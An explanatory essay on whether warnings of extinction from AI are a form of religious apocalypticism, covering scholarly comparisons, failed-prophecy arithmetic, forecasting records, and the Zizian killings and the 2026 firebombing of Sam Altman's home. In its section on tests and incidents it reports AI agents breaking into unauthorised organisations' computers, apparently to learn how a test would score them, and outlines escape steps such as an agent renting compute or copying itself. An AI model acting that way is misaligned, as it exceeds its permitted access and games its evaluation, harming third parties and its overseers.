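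In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular books about robots and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt alienated in this world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give people purified bodies to live in it. Geraci found the same elements in modern writers who resent the limits of the body and look forward to a virtual world. They hope to become immortal by copying their minds into machines, since a copy can always be copied again.

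Geraci later called Apocalyptic AI a new religious movement. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, he dates the true apocalypses to the centuries when Greeks and then Romans ruled over Israel. Their writers thought that evil was winning and that God would soon abolish it by transforming the world. He considers such believers "fundamentally optimistic". People react strongly to bad news and then worry less over time. An apocalyptic believer has a special reason to worry less, because she expects the crisis to end in redemption. If Geraci is right, the people most likely to neglect the dangers of AI are those who expect it to save them.

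His definition also excludes some people who warn about AI. He calls a film in which the world simply ends "eschatological" but not apocalyptic, because no new and better world follows. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and that nothing good would come of it, is not an apocalyptic thinker. CDAMM, however, classes the fear that technology will wipe out the human race as apocalyptic thinking. The two scholarly accounts therefore disagree about whether a plain warning of extinction is apocalyptic.

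Many people who warn about superintelligence, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, have also hoped for a better world. But they treat the good and bad futures as alternatives, whereas in the Book of Revelation the destruction has to happen before the new world can come.

### Thelot's six stages

Thelot (2026) extends the comparison with religion to people who warn about AI in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot divides prophecies of a violent end into six stages and finds each of them in talk about AI.

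| Stage | In prophecy | In talk about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is bad and people are disillusioned with it | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | A prophet warns of a cataclysm or a Coming | Technology will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine or collapse leaves only the worthy | People lose their jobs and society is in upheaval |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | A superintelligence without human values could end humanity |
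| Intervention | A god or another higher power saves humanity | A researcher works out how to give the machine human values |
| Utopia | An age of peace and justice begins | People live in abundance, on many planets or as software |

Thelot concludes from such similarities that the warnings matter less as a guide for policymakers than as a sign of old, repressed fears.

The right-hand column, though, combines the enthusiasts' promise, listed as prophecy, with the warners' fear, listed as existential risk. A programmer who expects AI to go badly and has no wish to live as software would find their own views in only one or two rows. Thelot also writes that in both stories the cataclysm is inevitable and must come before paradise. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down AI development, which would make no sense if he thought the cataclysm was inevitable, and he doesn't think paradise depends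 on it.

The stages also fit dangers that nobody doubts. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Large asteroids have hit the Earth, and one probably killed off the dinosaurs. If a pattern fits real dangers about as well as imaginary ones, finding it in a warning should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the danger is real.

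Thelot also asks who would get into the machine-made paradise, a separate question that deserves an answer. Facial recognition already misidentifies black and brown faces more often than white ones, and the technologies of escape would presumably go first to people who could pay for them. This is a good reason to ask whom AI is for, but it has little bearing on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

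### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but the ring explained how benzene reacts, and X-ray studies later confirmed it.

The origin of a belief matters when the believer has no other grounds for it. Suppose a man thinks a bridge is safe only because of his horoscope. The bridge may well be safe, but he has no reason to think so, and nobody should drive across on his word. If he also has an engineer's calculation of the load, people can check that, and the horoscope no longer matters. If someone warning about AI shows millennial biases of the kind Hughes described, that is a good reason to check their calculation twice, but it can't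 substitute for checking it.

Francis Galton's ambition for eugenics was openly religious, but eugenics was wrong for other reasons. In 1904 Galton, who coined the word, wanted eugenics to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", as van Geuns recalls in The Immanent Frame. Its claims about heredity were false, and doctors sterilised 60,000 to 70,000 people under eugenic programmes in the United States alone, by CDAMM's figures. Critics who objected only to Galton's religious tone would have missed both faults.

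### Löwith and Blumenberg on the idea of progress

German philosophers argued after the Second World War about a very similar charge against the modern belief in progress. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan revisits that argument in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* to see what it implies for AI.

In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is a form of Christian hope. In his account, Christians had taught Europeans to see history as moving towards salvation, and modern thinkers kept this view of history but removed God and called it progress. Löwith thought this discredited the modern age, because it claimed to have broken with religious dogma and to rely on reason alone.

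Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress grew out of the disappointment of Christian hope, and that nobody had stolen it. In his account, the apocalypse kept failing to arrive throughout the Middle Ages, and people gradually stopped feeling that God directed every moment of history from outside. They came to believe that they made their own history, and that it moved forward through their discoveries and inventions.

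Blumenberg admitted that something religious had survived. Christianity had taught people to expect answers to enormous questions, such as what history is for and how it will end. When the old answers no longer convinced people, they kept asking the questions and used the new idea of progress to answer them. He called this reoccupation. The idea of progress could support the claim that astronomers know more than they did in 1500, which is true and easy to show, but it was never fit to show that history as a whole is heading for a perfect society. Blumenberg blamed the earlier religion for this misuse, since it had created the demand for such answers.

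Moynihan's example is Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with great feeling about the eventual death of the universe and how it seemed to undo all human effort. A person feels cheated by that prospect only if some part of him expected human effort to have a lasting result.

It would be hard to prove either philosopher right, because nobody can rerun European history without Christianity. But even Löwith's version does less damage to warnings about AI than it did to the modern age. Defenders of the modern age claimed that it owed nothing to religion, so hidden religious origins would undermine their case. Someone who warns about AI doesn't need to make that claim. She could agree that she would never have thought about the end of the world without the Book of Revelation, and still ask her critic which step of her argument is wrong.

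### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has some stake in the subject's reputation, but he finds more religious parallels in it than most of its critics do. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God who had unlimited power over matter and mind and was not bound by any human idea of goodness. They distinguished what this God could do from what he had committed himself to doing. Moynihan compares this to the distinction researchers now draw between an unaligned superintelligence and an aligned one. He also sees the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought they could become divine by throwing off every moral restraint, as forerunners of the accelerationists.

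Moynihan still thinks the risks from AI are real, partly because he distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, since the wicked are punished, the good are rewarded, and everything that happened turns out to have had a purpose. Extinction ends that order because no one who cared about right and wrong is left. As he puts it, "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction heralds only the ending of sense". In a 2020 book, he argued that people could not really think of human extinction until modern times, and complained that other writers had mistaken the idea for the old prophecy of apocalypse.

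The distinction is clear in theory, but people can confuse the two ideas. Moynihan now suspects that he did so himself at the end of that book, where he wrote about an ultimate triumph of intellect over nature. He thinks it is especially tempting to stretch the idea of existential risk too far because it fits so well into the gap that religion left.

Moynihan thinks the clearest overstretching is in people's hopes for superintelligence. Some expect an aligned superintelligence to give final answers to all of humanity's questions, and they want to lock those answers in and spread them through the universe. He replies that people's values have always changed as they learned more, and that values nobody could revise would be a kind of tyranny. He wants to make the world "survivable rather than solved". He also warns that a sense of infinite importance can make people rash.

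Blumenberg's theory suggests asking what question a claim about AI is supposed to answer. Engineers can work on whether an AI system could escape its developers' control within ten years, but not on what the human story is leading up to. A claim about superintelligence that seems to answer the second question has probably taken on a religious role. The same person may make both kinds of claim in one paragraph, so readers have to separate them. A reader who rejects the religious claim still has to deal with the engineering one.

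### The record of failed prophecies

The better argument against the warnings is that past predictions of the end of the world have all failed. This argument doesn't depend on where the warnings came from. Wikipedia's list of predicted dates has more than 200 entries, according to Thelot, starting in the first century and mostly from Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

Briggs (2022) made the argument in *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagined a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20, and that people will have heaven on earth if they are ready and will all die if they are not. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form. He gave arguments of this form very close to zero weight, because humanity had heard many of them and all had been wrong. Surveys of experts wouldn't persuade him much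 either, because in earlier cases the experts on the prophecy were the people who believed it.

His reasoning can be put into numbers with a rule that the French mathematician Laplace worked out for predicting from a bare record. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a short run of failures doesn't make success look impossible. With 200 failed prophecies and no successful ones, the rule gives the next prophecy a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%.

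That figure is only a starting point, because Bayes' theorem then lets evidence about the particular case change it. A chance of 1 in 202 is the same as odds of 1 to 201. Suppose that everything people know about AI, from how the systems work to how they behave in tests, is twenty times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. The odds become

(1 / 201) × 20 = 20 / 201

which is a probability of 20/221, or about 9 percent. Someone who begins by treating AI warnings as one more doomsday prophecy can therefore end up very near Toby Ord's 10 percent. The twenty is invented, though, and nearly everything depends on it. If the evidence were only twice as likely in a world where the danger is real, the result would be about 1 percent. The failed prophecies don't settle the matter either way, and the argument has to move on to how good the evidence is.

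### Choosing what to compare the warnings with

The 200 failures matter only if a warning about AI belongs on the same list, and most replies to Briggs addressed whether it does. One commenter imagined a physicist in 1942 who says that atomic weapons are coming and that humanity might die out if it isn't ready. He also imagined an Aztec ruler in 1519 whose scouts report strangers in giant boats. The ruler's priests have been wrong about the end of the world many times, so he ignores the report, and the strangers destroy his civilisation. The commenter thought AI resembled an invasion by people with better technology at least as much as it resembled the Second Coming.

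This makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose someone lists ten warnings about new technologies or foreign invaders and finds that three came true. Laplace's rule gives the next warning a probability of (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or one in three, and the same twentyfold evidence raises that to 91 percent. These figures are also invented. The atomic bomb was built, but it has not killed everyone. Any list with warnings that came true has to include disasters short of extinction, so it supports a forecast of serious harm much better than a forecast of extinction.

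Even the religious list is weaker evidence than it seems, because Laplace's rule treats every entry as a separate trial. Many prophets worked from the same few pages of scripture, and some predicted the end several times. Copying makes their long record of failure weaker evidence, as it does the agreement between enthusiasts and warners. If the 200 entries amount to ten independent attempts, the starting figure is 1 in 12 and the final one is 65 percent.

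A sensible way to choose among such lists is to ask why the old predictions failed. A preacher who calculates the date of the Second Coming from numbers in the Book of Daniel fails because those numbers have no connection with future events. His failure is evidence against anyone else who calculates the same way, whatever they predict. It is much weaker evidence against someone who uses similar words but reasons from how a machine works. Environmentalists also say that human greed is bringing disaster and that humanity must change its ways, as another of Briggs's readers pointed out. Climate scientists still deserve a hearing, because they have measured the warming.

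A different contributor to the forum used the comparison with climate science against the AI warners. Seventeen older climate models all predicted warming, and ten got the rate about right. AI researchers have a far worse record. A British report of 1973 found them disappointed after twenty-five years of high hopes, and in 1992 Japan closed a much-advertised project to build intelligent computers after spending about $850 million on it. This comparison is fairer than the one with prophets because it is based on past forecasts by AI experts. It counts heavily against the dates they predict, but less against the claim that powerful AI would be dangerous, which could be true whether the machine arrives in 2030 or 2130.

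Another reply to Briggs kept his religious story but changed the facts. The commenter imagined that anyone who learned the right ritual could already pray to the approaching god and get useful results, that companies had made billions of dollars from prayer, and that the prayers worked better every year. In that case, he or she wrote, people should take the god's approach very seriously.

Briggs later replied to a reader with a Chinese upbringing, who thought the post presumed that something like religion is nearly universal among humans and found that idea alien. He wrote that he still thought messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, but that this was no reason to be complacent about AI. People from Christian cultures, he suggested, might simply be using a familiar story to express a worry about something new.

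### Why the record contains no extinctions

Counting failed predictions has another problem when the prediction is that everybody will die. If such a prediction had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so any list of predicted extinctions that someone can read will contain no successes, however dangerous the world is.

Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. On half of them the chance of extinction is 1 percent a century, and on the other half it is 50 percent. After five centuries, about 475 of the safer planets still have inhabitants, but only about 16 of the dangerous ones do. A historian on any surviving planet will find that every past prediction of extinction failed, whichever kind of planet she lives on. She may reason that 97 percent of the surviving planets are the safer kind, so hers probably is too. Others would object that she could not have found any other record,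 so she can learn nothing from it. Philosophers have not settled who is right.

The difficulty doesn't explain why the prophets have no recorded successes, since most of them expected some people to be left, saved or damned, who could have recorded one. It also matters little for assessing AI risk, because even the historian's optimistic reasoning applies only to dangers her planet has already faced for centuries, which don't include superintelligence.

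### What happens when a prophecy fails

Failed prophets have a reputation for becoming more certain after their predicted date passes. If people who warn about AI do the same, that would be a good reason to distrust them. The reputation owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

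The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. Several times, the saucers did not arrive when expected. Early in the morning of the 21st, Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and looked for converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort a person feels when facts contradict a belief she has given up a lot for. She can reduce the discomfort by persuading other people that the belief is true.

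Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used papers from Festinger's newly opened archive to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been looking for recruits for months. Its members published letters in a magazine, planned a book and lectured visiting teenagers, and Martin believed extraterrestrials had ordered her in the spring to spread the news. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who sold cemetery plots, and they treated this as part of a quiet period. But they presented the hour and a half she spent doing the same with an air force sergeant on 18 December as evidence of new zeal.

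Riecken even helped to produce the famous message. The group revered him as "Brother Henry", and he did nothing to discourage them. After the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Then he came back and announced that all his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the light.

Kelly says that Martin recanted afterwards and the group broke up. He adds that researchers who studied other disappointed groups, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that failure made people less keen to win converts. He thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because collapsed groups are harder to find and study.

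In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly's focus on recruitment was too narrow, because Martin and her closest followers became more committed to their wider belief in UFOs. He also doubts that the faults of one study do much to weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance. Martin went on channelling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra. She suggested that the promised ascent might have been spiritual, and conceded that nobody can predict the exact day of such events.

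Martin gave up the date but kept the beliefs behind it. Something similar could be said of Yudkowsky, who still expects superintelligence although his target of 2010 has passed, and of physicists who have been wrong for decades about when fusion power will arrive but still think it's possible. To distinguish the physicists from Martin, one has to look at how they respond to a failed prediction.

### Forecasts that can fail

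Some warnings about AI give no date by which they could be proved wrong. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, so humanity's survival is not evidence against it until somebody has built superintelligence. That doesn't make the claim false, but Yudkowsky and Soares get no credit for a prediction that nobody could yet have shown to be wrong.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, took a bigger risk in April 2025 when it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. In one of its two endings, they kill nearly everyone. The group has since graded its predictions against events and published revised dates. In one revision, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task an AI can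 complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which anyone can check against later measurements.

Grading oneself is better than not being graded, but an outsider would be a stricter examiner. A forecaster could also revise for ever and always keep the end a few years away, as some religious groups have done. One protection is to score each forecast as it stood when the forecaster made it. A common score is

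(p − o)²

where p is the probability she gave and o is 1 if the event happened by the date and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who was 90 percent sure of superintelligence by a certain year, and was wrong, scores 0.81. Someone who gave it 20 percent scores 0.04. Both can revise their dates the next morning, but the scores stay as they are, and a person with many scores like the first should become less confident.

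Other forecasters expect to wait much longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events) in 2047. Part of the gap comes from how the institute defined AGI, as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. But the institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

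This panel's forecasts challenge the view that belief in AGI is a cult of the imminent end, since its members expect AGI within the lifetime of today's students and were willing to quantify their doubts. The forecasts also challenge warnings that treat 2027 or 2030 as settled, because many experienced forecasters disagree. Predicting when AGI will arrive doesn't establish how dangerous it would be.

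### Evidence from tests and incidents

People who distrust both prophets and forecasters can look at what current systems do. METR, an independent organisation, tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. It then works out the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. That length was a few minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and half a day or more for the best models of early 2026. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours.

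These results are evidence about whether machines could ever do long, difficult work without help, which used to be a matter of opinion. They don't show what goals a machine would pursue. A model that can write software for twelve hours may still be very bad at tasks METR didn't set, such as dealing with a suspicious supplier.

Incidents in 2026 provided some evidence about how AI systems behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that, during security tests, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems that nobody had authorised them to attack. METR examined the largest case and concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be finding out how the test would score them. People who warn about AI have long argued that a machine will use whatever means help it towards its goal, unless its makers have given it a reason not to. These agents apparently had an ordinary goal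 and pursued it by means that their makers had not intended.

A sceptic can fairly answer that these were ordinary security failures, because the companies had told the agents to practise hacking without adequate security in place. People also discovered what had happened and intervened. Nothing in the incidents suggests that the agents wanted to harm humanity or could have resisted a determined effort to stop them.

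To see how far such evidence goes, suppose someone breaks the path to extinction into four steps, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. She puts the chance that people will build a superintelligence at 80 percent, that it will act against its makers' wishes at 30 percent, that it will escape their control at 40 percent, and that it will then defeat every attempt to stop it and kill everyone at 10 percent. Her estimate of the risk is

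0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. Now the incidents persuade her to raise both of the middle figures to 60 percent. The result is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03

Her estimate has tripled but is still only 3 percent, because the incidents gave her no reason to change the last figure. Another person could accept the same evidence, put that figure at 90 percent, and arrive at an estimate of 26 percent. They could argue about the figure more usefully if trials had tested whether an escaped agent can earn money to rent its own computers, or copy itself faster than engineers can delete the copies.

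## Ritual, group pressure and violence

A group can't correct a bad estimate of the risk if its doubters keep quiet. Strong convictions about superintelligence may silence doubters, and since 2025 critics have also blamed those convictions for violence.

### "Feel the AGI"

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. According to taz, which names no source, he saw himself as a kind of spiritual guide to the company and had his employees chant "Feel the AGI!" Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had reported the chant in The Atlantic in November 2023, based on interviews with current and former employees. They wrote that it took place at the company's 2022 holiday party, and that Sutskever had burned a wooden effigy of an unaligned AI at a retreat for the company's leaders.

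In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection, though he added that going into the bunker would be optional. Fortune (2025) took these remarks from excerpts of Hao's book, for which she interviewed some 90 current and former employees, and attributed them to people who were present. *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* (Al-Sibai) also relies on Hao's reporting, so the two articles are effectively one source.

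Sutskever probably did say and do these things. Hao had many informants, although most were anonymous and nearly every account relies on her reporting. It is less clear what he and his colleagues meant by them. Walmart's staff also have a company cheer, and nobody concludes from it that they worship the company. taz also mentions Christian prayer groups at Google DeepMind, but Christians who pray at work are not worshipping AI.

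A chant can discourage dissent even if it began as a joke. An employee who privately thinks that AGI is decades away might hear forty colleagues chanting and conclude that she is the only doubter. Several of them may share her doubts and assume that she believes. Nobody has measured whether this happened at OpenAI, and the company's later history offers mixed evidence. Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, so leading the chants had not made him obedient. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Some surely meant it, but others may have signed because they were afraid to stand out or worried about the shares they hoped to sell.

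Money may have been a stronger pressure to stay silent than a party chant. In 2024 Vox reported that employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

Some insiders have since spoken out. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was terrified by the pace of AI development. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, warned in a resignation letter published in February 2026 that the world was in peril. Between these two announcements, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, organised an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

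Adler and Sharma made their announcements as they left, however, and resignations can leave a company with less disagreement. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 researchers have serious doubts and half of them resign. The doubters' share of the remaining staff falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. A company that wanted to know what its staff thought could ask them for anonymous estimates of the risk and publish the whole range.

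Outside the offices, people seem to disagree freely. Ozy Brennan, who has friends at Anthropic and knows others who consider the company part of the problem, told Religion News Service about parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". Brennan called this a very weird social environment.

### The Zizians

The people outsiders call Zizians had stopped going to those parties. They gathered around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, who broke with the rationalist community and came to regard it as an enemy. ABC News' *What to know about the killing of a Border Patrol agent* reports that police arrested LaSota and three others in November 2019 at a protest outside a California retreat centre where a rationalist group was holding an event. The four said they were protesting against sexual misconduct in the group. Anna Salamon, who runs the Center for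 Applied Rationality, said LaSota's followers were "extremely vulnerable and isolated" when they left with LaSota.

Investigators have linked the Zizians to six deaths. The first followed a rent dispute in Vallejo, California, where their landlord, Curtis Lind, had gone to court to evict several of them. Prosecutors say three tenants attacked him in November 2022, two days before the eviction deadline. Lind was impaled with a sword and lost an eye, but he survived and shot dead one of the three, Emma Borhanian, which prosecutors judged to be self-defence. That New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, whose daughter Michelle was involved with the group, at their home in Pennsylvania. On 17 January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent named David Maland and a Zizian named Felix Bauckholt died in a shootout after a traffic stop in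 Vermont.

Seven members were in jail awaiting trial by February 2026, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. One of them, Daniel Blank, was released on bail later that month (Fortune, 2026). Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham are charged with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, although Lind fired the shot. Maximilian Snyder is charged with murdering Lind. All three have pleaded not guilty, according to Head Topics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*.

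In June 2026, prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. The district attorney said, "We don't have a smoking gun", according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. The prosecution's evidence includes shell casings from her garden in Vermont that match those at the scene, and a recording on which someone outside the house says "Mom". Zajko denies the killings and has suggested that her father shot her mother and then himself.

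In the Vermont case, prosecutors are seeking the death penalty against Teresa Youngblut, who pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland (VTDigger, 2025). Court records allege that Youngblut got out of the car and fired without warning. Youngblut's lawyer disputes the official account of the events before the shooting. Agents had said they stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. According to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the lawyer wrote that the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of smuggling migrants. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that the judge, impatient with the slow exchange of evidence, set another hearing for 23 November.

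No prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing firearms as a fugitive. The Baltimore Banner reported that a judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation after her lawyer raised the question of whether she was fit to stand trial. Ngo reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a very hostile account, that she has since chosen to represent herself and that the trial is due to begin on 8 March 2027. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that the group was a cult.

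The group's beliefs about AI are less well documented than its court cases. Head Topics, summarising a book by Ngo, says members feared an AI doomsday but also hoped that AI would make them immortal. Many peaceful transhumanists have shared both this fear and this hope. Members were also committed to veganism and animal rights. LaSota wrote that the two halves of a brain can have different values and genders and "often desire to kill each other".

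LaSota's blog also drew on the decision theory discussed on LessWrong, the source of Roko's basilisk. Readers of the blog have described a rule of never giving in to a threat, whatever the consequences, so that nobody gains by making one. Such a rule may deter a blackmailer, but it won't deter a landlord who will sue for unpaid rent whether or not he expects a fight. No one has proven that any such reasoning influenced the people now facing trial.

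The six people who died were a landlord, a married couple, a border agent and two members of the group. None is known to have been building AI, so fear of superintelligence doesn't explain who the victims were. That fear may have helped to hold the group together, since people who think the fate of the world depends on them have a reason to cut off friends who disagree. Members who did so would have had few people left to tell them when they were wrong, about AI or anything else.

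### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack of 10 April 2026 had a much more direct link to AI. At about four in the morning, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate alight. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Gold's *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder* reports the FBI's allegation that he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he wanted to "kill anyone inside". Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

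Prosecutors in San Francisco charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other crimes. Federal prosecutors added charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. If convicted, he could face up to 30 years in prison, according to Hayek (2026), in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*. Moreno-Gama faces 13 felony charges in all and has no previous criminal record.

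The authorities describe a planned attack, and KPRC's *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* (2026) reports that they are treating it as domestic terrorism. Officers say they found kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning". According to Local News Matters, the document allegedly advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The federal complaint quotes the suspect's writing about "our impending extinction". Religion News Service found that he had mused about violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI chat server. In a podcast interview that January, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence.

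His parents and his lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. They have an interest in saying so, just as prosecutors have an interest in stressing his planning, and both may be right. A person can be ill and still buy kerosene, choose an address and travel from Texas. Illness could also have affected what he did with an idea he picked up while well.

### Who is to blame

According to Religion News Service, Marc Andreessen wrote on X on the day of the attack that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible when their followers turn violent. He added a photograph of Charles Manson. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that other Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

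The legal part of Andreessen's charge is weak. The Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* protects advocacy of violence unless it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A book that predicts human extinction and asks governments for a ban falls far short of that exception. Manson is also a poor comparison, because a jury convicted him of murder for killings he had directed.

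Someone who tells a large audience that a few companies are about to kill everyone can foresee that some unstable person will hear it. If the warning is true, keeping quiet would be much worse. But the author can still avoid portraying engineers as murderers and say plainly what readers should not do. The same standard applies to Andreessen, whose manifesto calls deaths caused by slowing AI down a form of murder. If one of its readers attacked a regulator, Andreessen would presumably deny that the attack made him a cult leader.

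AI safety campaigners overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction" and put some of the blame on accelerationists. His appeal to law is consistent with his belief that a superintelligence would be fatal no matter who built it. If that is true, stopping one executive would achieve nothing while his rivals carried on, and only governments could stop them all.

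His critics can point to his 2023 essay in *Time*, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was referring to states enforcing an international agreement, and most people accept that police may use force where private citizens may not. Still, a reader who comes to believe that some data centres are worth bombing may forget that he meant only states should do it.

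### What a few attacks can show about belief

Greg Epstein, the Harvard chaplain, told Religion News Service that each side is so "deeply confident that their view of AI justifies almost anything". Believing that everyone's survival is at stake could lead someone to think so. If an attack had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which seems to outweigh the life of any executive.

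The sum leaves out the chance that the attack makes extinction more likely, for example by discrediting everybody who warns about it. Suppose the chance of preventing the catastrophe is two in a million and the chance of bringing it about is three in a million. The expected result is then

(0.000002 − 0.000003) × 8 billion = −8,000 lives

Nobody can estimate such chances to the nearest millionth, so the calculation can't justify anything. The rule against killing people exists partly for this situation, because someone who thinks he has found an exception is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

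Nearly all believers keep to that rule. Of Billet's participants, 28.9 percent expected the world to end in their lifetime. If that share holds for the 260 million or so American adults, about 75 million people believe it, and hardly any of them attack anyone because of it. A person who attacks an AI company is likely to fear AI, almost by definition, but a person who fears AI is very unlikely to attack a company. Andreessen's accusation is persuasive because it confuses these two probabilities.

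Fear of extinction from AI could still slightly raise a person's tiny chance of committing violence. Testing this would require comparing people who have this fear with people of the same age, sex and mental health who do not. One attack is far too little data for that comparison. When an event has happened once, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number in a period of the same length runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. The true rate could be about forty times lower than one per period, or more than five times higher.

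The belief may also have mattered by supplying a target. Without a fear of AI, a troubled young man might have attacked someone else, hurt himself, or done nothing. Nobody can say which, though the alleged list of executives makes it hard to argue that his fear was irrelevant. The firebombing is not evidence about whether that fear is justified.

### Keeping campaigns peaceful

Organisations that warn about AI have some means of keeping their supporters from violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous research, has a code of conduct that forbids violence at its protests. In November 2025 another protest group, Stop AI, announced that it had expelled a member who, by its account, had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence. It said it had also warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. Telling the police was the more useful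 step, because expulsion alone would have left him angry and unwatched. But a code of conduct covers only people who join, so it may not reach someone who reads alone or posts on a chat server.

It is uncertain how much the violence has damaged the warners' public standing. It gave their opponents a new argument, and the warners had to spend time condemning a crime instead of discussing AI. Research by the political scientist Omar Wasow suggests that they were right to worry. He found that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s tended to win over white American voters, while violent ones tended to drive them away. But those protests involved crowds, and voters may judge a movement less harshly for the act of one man whom its leaders condemned at once. A pollster who had asked about extinction from AI just before April 2026 could ask again, but would have to separate the effect of the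 firebomb from that of the year's other news, including AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

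## How churches and other established religions have responded

People who warn about AI risk have also gained mainstream religious allies. Since 2025, the Catholic Church, prominent American evangelicals and some Jewish leaders have asked for limits on AI. These allies already have a religion, so they don't need to look to a superintelligence for salvation, and some of them think doing so would be a sin.

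### The charge of idolatry

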